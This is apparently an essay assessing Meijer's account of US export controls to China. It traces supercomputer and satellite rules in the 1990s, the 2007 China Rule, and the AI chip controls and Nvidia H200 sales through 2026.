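The missing cost estimate would not have been hard to make. Reinsch told the hearing that sending someone for six weeks to inspect 20 machines might cost $30,000 or $40,000, which is at most $2,000 a machine. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the government approved 1,924 computers for China between November 1997 and August 1999. At that rate, inspecting all of them would have cost less than $4 million in travel. That is cheap for a national security programme, but the inspectors would still have learned little about how the Chinese were using the machines.

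### What delay could have achieved

Ordinary computers soon passed the old thresholds. By October 1999 two American companies were selling single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktops reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The 77 machines that China bought in 1996 and 1997 had a combined rating of about 239,000 MTOPS, equal to the combined rating of 20 to 40 of those desktops. Matching that performance in practice would take more desktops, because linked computers lose some of their power in communicating with one another.

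This supports the case for looser controls, because a fixed threshold of 7,000 MTOPS would have covered office computers within about eight years. But it also supports the case against loosening them, because China could have had less computing power during those years. The study had concluded almost at the start of that period that controls could no longer work.

The value of the time depends on what China would have done with the computers. A June 1998 Energy Department study, quoted by GAO, found that of the countries it examined, China had the nuclear programme that high-performance computers could help most, especially under a test ban. A country with good data from past tests can use computers to replace some future tests. Reinsch countered that the United States had designed all the bombs in its arsenal with less computing power than many workstations had by 1998. Both claims can be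 true, because designing a bomb with the help of tests is a different task from improving one without them, but neither shows how much China gained.

The government kept raising the threshold. For civilian buyers in Tier 3, it rose to 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999. The government stopped treating military buyers separately in 2000, and by March 2002 the threshold was 190,000. Faster chips explain only part of the increase. Reinsch had told the Senate that chip performance doubles every 18 months, which gives roughly a hundredfold increase in ten years, but the 2002 threshold was nearly a thousand times the 1992 one. Much of the rest came from a decision to treat large multiprocessor machines as ordinary goods. The 2002 figure matched a popular 32-processor server. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the administration had not adequately justified the increase to 190,000 either.

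### Satellites

A company that launches an American satellite on a Chinese rocket has to send the satellite to China, where the company's engineers work alongside the people who build the rocket. The main worry was that these engineers would help China improve its rockets, because much of the same technology goes into ballistic missiles. Since the Tiananmen sanctions, these launches had required a presidential waiver. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to Commerce, so they counted as dual-use goods instead of munitions.

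In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under the Republican congressman Christopher Cox to investigate allegations that two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China during such launches. The committee published a declassified version of its report in May 1999. By then Congress had already returned satellite licensing to the State Department, a change that took effect in March.

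According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary of the Cox Report, the committee also found that Chinese buyers had got around the controls on computers, that American officials had not monitored exports properly, and that Chinese users were linking weaker machines to get more power. The committee wanted the United States to lower the thresholds for China if Beijing refused proper inspections, and to press other computer-making countries to adopt similar policies. The administration agreed that inspections mattered but said no country would accept unannounced ones.

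American satellite makers later lost market share, and the industry blamed the State Department's stricter licensing. This is more plausible than the computer makers' equivalent complaint, because customers who disliked the American rules could already buy comparable satellites from European companies. But the loss does not prove that the rules were responsible, since European makers may have been improving anyway and the American share also depends on how many satellites American customers order. A better test would be whether American firms lost more business among customers who wanted a Chinese launch than among those who did not.

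### Where the records qualify Meijer's account

Much of the loss of control over computers that Meijer describes was an American choice. By 1999 the rules let companies send chips of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian users in China, who could assemble them into larger machines. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that the United States helps create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. The Stanford study itself suggested in 1998 that officials should review each computer at the highest performance it could reach after upgrades. GAO thought that this and similar changes would make such machines controllable again.

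The allies' behaviour supports Meijer's argument better. Germany and Japan controlled exports of their own computers much as the United States did, but foreign officials told the auditors that they did not enforce American rules on the resale of unlicensed American machines. An American computer sold freely in Germany could therefore be resold to China without breaking any rule that Germany enforced. To close this route, the United States would have had to restrict sales to allies, as Reinsch pointed out, or persuade them to enforce the American rules.

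Unlike later interviews, the records show how officials defended Washington's change of mind in the 1990s. The 1997 law required the president to assess how foreign military use of newly decontrolled computers would affect American security. Instead, as GAO complained, President Clinton's report of July 1999 discussed the importance of a strong computer industry to American security, which was the Run Faster argument. Reinsch had made the same case to the Senate a year earlier. He said that the Defense Department itself had proposed the 1995 thresholds, and that it depended on computer companies' success abroad because it provided less than a tenth of their business. His testimony is good evidence of what officials believed by 1998, but it came three years after the decision, and there were no minutes to show what they had said at the time.

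The same records make it doubtful that lost sales could have slowed research much. Exports made up roughly half of the industry's revenue, and only about 6 per cent of American high-performance computer exports went to Tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997. If the machines sold for similar prices, a complete ban on sales to all 50 Tier 3 countries would have cost the companies about 3 per cent of their high-performance business. That cost would have risen because the Chinese market was growing fast, but the administration's report gave no evidence that licensing was a significant burden.

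The audits could not show whether the looser controls had done any harm. When Senator Carl Levin asked whether GAO had reached a conclusion on that, Johnson replied, "We don't have that kind of capability."

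## What trade data and the AI chip controls show about the book's claims

GAO's auditors could not measure how the looser rules of the 1990s affected China's capabilities. Economists have since measured some effects of a stricter rule, the China Rule of June 2007, which required licences for certain dual-use goods sold for military use in China. Meijer's last chapter before the conclusion is about this rule.

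### The China Rule

The Commerce Department's July 2006 draft rule covered 77 product groups. After public comments, the department dropped 18 and kept 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares affected Chinese firms, defined as those that had imported products from any of the 59 controlled groups before 2007, with firms that had imported only from the dropped groups. It uses customs, research and patent records to measure how the difference between the two sets of firms changed after the rule.

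| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Affected firms' imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Affected firms' R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Affected firms' patent applications | +41.3% |
| Related patent applications by the affected firms' Chinese suppliers | +361% |

The import figures are hard to reconcile with Meijer's first finding. CoCom had ended 13 years earlier and other countries were free to sell to China, but they did not make up for the lost American goods, so the United States could apparently still deny China some goods on its own.

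But when the Commerce Department chose the 59 groups, it considered each item's military use first, then the size of American exports, then whether other countries supplied it. The list probably leaned towards goods that China would struggle to buy elsewhere, so the result provides little evidence about products with many suppliers.

The rule also stopped more trade than it had to. An exporter needed a licence only if it knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Small American firms could not work out their customers' ties to the Chinese military, and many avoided the risk by not selling at all. The Run Faster coalition had warned of this.

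The research figures support Meijer's claim that China was getting better at making advanced goods itself, and suggest that American controls helped it improve. Firms affected by the controls filed more patents, including in unrelated fields, while their suppliers concentrated on the controlled technologies.

Beijing's promotion of its electronics industry in those years may also explain some of this. The controlled goods leaned towards electrical machinery, including semiconductors, and the dropped ones towards optical and surgical instruments. The study's main comparison accounts for differences between counties and for each firm's earlier growth, but not for a national programme that favoured one industry.

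Patent applications are also a poor measure of whether the rule held back the Chinese military. A firm that has lost a good American component may do more research and file more applications, yet still make a worse product. Military inventions may never appear in public patent records, and Liu and colleagues list the secrecy of security-related technology among the obstacles to research on export controls. Their study shows that the rule cut imports and raised Chinese research effort, but it is still unknown whether the Chinese military ended up further behind.

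### From the largest possible lead to the H200

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan shared the Run Faster coalition's aim of a lasting American lead, but he wanted to slow China's progress as well as speed up America's.

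The new rule came on 7 October and required licences to sell China the most advanced chips for training and running AI models, as well as the equipment for making advanced chips. It also applied to many foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used American tools or software, as practically every advanced manufacturer does, so a Chinese buyer could not avoid the rule simply by ordering from Taiwan.

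A chip needed a licence if it reached two thresholds at once:

- Processing power of 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed.
- A data link of 600 gigabytes per second. The link matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold the A100, which performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, and the chip's link ran at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia slowed the link to 400, left the processing power alone and sold the chip in China as the A800. It did much the same with its next chip, the H100, and called the result the H800.

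In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test and added one for processing power relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing power was rated at 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which scores almost 16,000, more than three times the original threshold. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026 and charged a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. The more advanced Blackwell chips stayed off limits. This policy of selling China the previous generation but not the newest is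 close to the one Sullivan had abandoned.

### The trade at the end of 2026

Washington approved far more chips than China took. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as approved but not shipped. The first H200s under Chinese import licences arrived in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but that buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

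By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to an earlier report, Beijing would probably approve fewer than 200,000 in total, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in three months.

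Chinese users also obtain chips illegally or use chips abroad by remote connection. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In mid-November the administration issued a remote-access rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China to identify their users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing because of the risk of diversion.

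Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November (NPR, 2026, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

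The same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their contents:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
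- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor their inventory.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

None of the three was law when Huang testified.

### Has concentrated supply restored control?

*Trading with the Enemy* came out six years before the October 2022 rule, so applying its four causes to AI chips goes beyond what Meijer claimed in it. Alter reviewed the book after strict controls returned. The other evidence here comes from people making their own arguments about customs data, CoCom or this year's chip sales.

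Meijer's point about the spread of commercial technology fits AI chips only in part. They are ordinary commercial goods used in data centres worldwide, but very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the leading ones and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that control of such choke points lets Washington cut off a rival. If they are right, by 2022 the United States had regained leverage it had lacked over computers in the 1990s, and the "hopelessness of containment" applied only to certain products at a certain time.

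Reinsch argued in 1998 that a weapons programme needed perhaps ten computers, and no control can reliably stop so few. Small leaks do less damage with AI chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and serving it to millions of users takes many more.

The prices buyers pay for Nvidia servers also suggest that comparable Chinese ones are hard to get. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times its price a year earlier. One with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million. But Beijing's own import limits and the growing demand for AI must account for some of the H200's price.

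In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) accept that the choke points exist but doubt that Washington can exploit them for long. They draw three lessons from CoCom.

One is that control lists grow. The Pentagon's 1976 Bucy Report recommended controlling know-how as well as products. It argued that even computers for commercial use merited control because they improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to stop cooperating. The chip controls have also grown, from chips and equipment to rented computing. But controls don't always grow. CoCom's list shrank in 1991, and although Lind and Mastanduno saw early signs that the second Trump administration would keep expanding the chip controls, it then approved the H200 for export. These reversals are also a problem for the choke-point argument,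 because a choke point gives no leverage to a government that decides to sell.

Their second lesson is that CoCom leaked. The Soviet Union obtained much of what it wanted through smuggling, espionage and third countries, and fell behind mainly because its economy could not put the technology to use. They cite the Pentagon's export control director, who estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing technology than the Soviet Union was, and Huawei, the telecommunications company that Washington cut off from American chips, recovered and built its own operating system. If Soviet inefficiency accounted for much of CoCom's effect, the same controls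 should achieve less against China, and I find no good answer to this in the choke-point argument.

The third lesson is that Meijer's point about weakened multilateral controls still holds. The Wassenaar Arrangement is little help against China because Russia, a member, has obstructed updates to the control lists. Washington has relied instead on applying its own rules abroad and on separate deals with the Netherlands and Japan, which feel less threatened by China and have more trade to lose. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China. The MATCH Act's deadline for allies suggests that many in Congress do not expect them to adopt US controls willingly.

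### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Meijer's claim about China's growing ability to make advanced goods is harder to test, because sales and quality support different conclusions. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market, while AsiaOne says Chinese alternatives don't yet match the H200's capabilities. Both can be true when Beijing keeps most H200s out. Sales in a protected market show that Chinese firms can produce chips in quantity, but not that they can compete with Nvidia on equal terms.

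Beijing's import limits also contradict an assumption behind the debates of the 1990s, that China would buy whatever Washington agreed to sell. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. Beijing seems to be using American chips to fill a gap until its own industry can. Three years of controls had given it good reason to avoid depending on American suppliers, and the 2007 study found a similar turn to domestic research, so lifting a control may not bring back the old market.

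Chinese AI models have stayed fairly close behind the best American ones, but the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows why it is hard to conclude from this that the chip controls failed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, American chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall below the 2022 thresholds and that were legal to export to China while those thresholds applied. It also saved computing power through better algorithms, such as using only a small part of V3's network for each word or fragment of text. And OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which gives a model some of a stronger model's abilities without the computing that produced them.

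Rented computing abroad and smuggled chips narrow the gap further. A small gap could therefore mean that the controls work badly, or that they limit access to chips well but Chinese developers catch up by other means. Determining which is true would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips.

### The pressure to sell

Domestic pressure, the last of Meijer's causes, is easy to see in the H200 decision. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, who argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the licensing bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The tariff also gave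 the government a share of the proceeds, which the computer makers of the 1990s never offered.

The Run Faster argument depends on lost sales hurting American research, which is doubtful for the H200. $2.4 billion is only about 4 per cent even of Nvidia's total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier, which was $57 billion. If Nvidia can sell every advanced chip that TSMC makes for it, a lost Chinese order costs it even less, because another customer will buy the chips.

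Banning weaker products, however, would cost Nvidia substantial revenue. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its export-compliant graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The revenue argument is therefore much stronger against broad controls, which would cover these weaker products, than against narrow ones. The Run Faster coalition wanted to draw the line in roughly the same place.

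Diplomacy mattered as well as profit. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau is part of Commerce. Meijer's 2015 article on the 1980s described similar conflicts.

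Congress is now pushing strongly the other way. Nvidia helped keep a chip bill out of the defence package in 2025, but by November 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). At Huang's hearing, Scott said that profit would never come before patriotism. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both senators described a straight trade-off between security and commerce, which, in Meijer's account, a growing number of people in Washington had stopped believing in.
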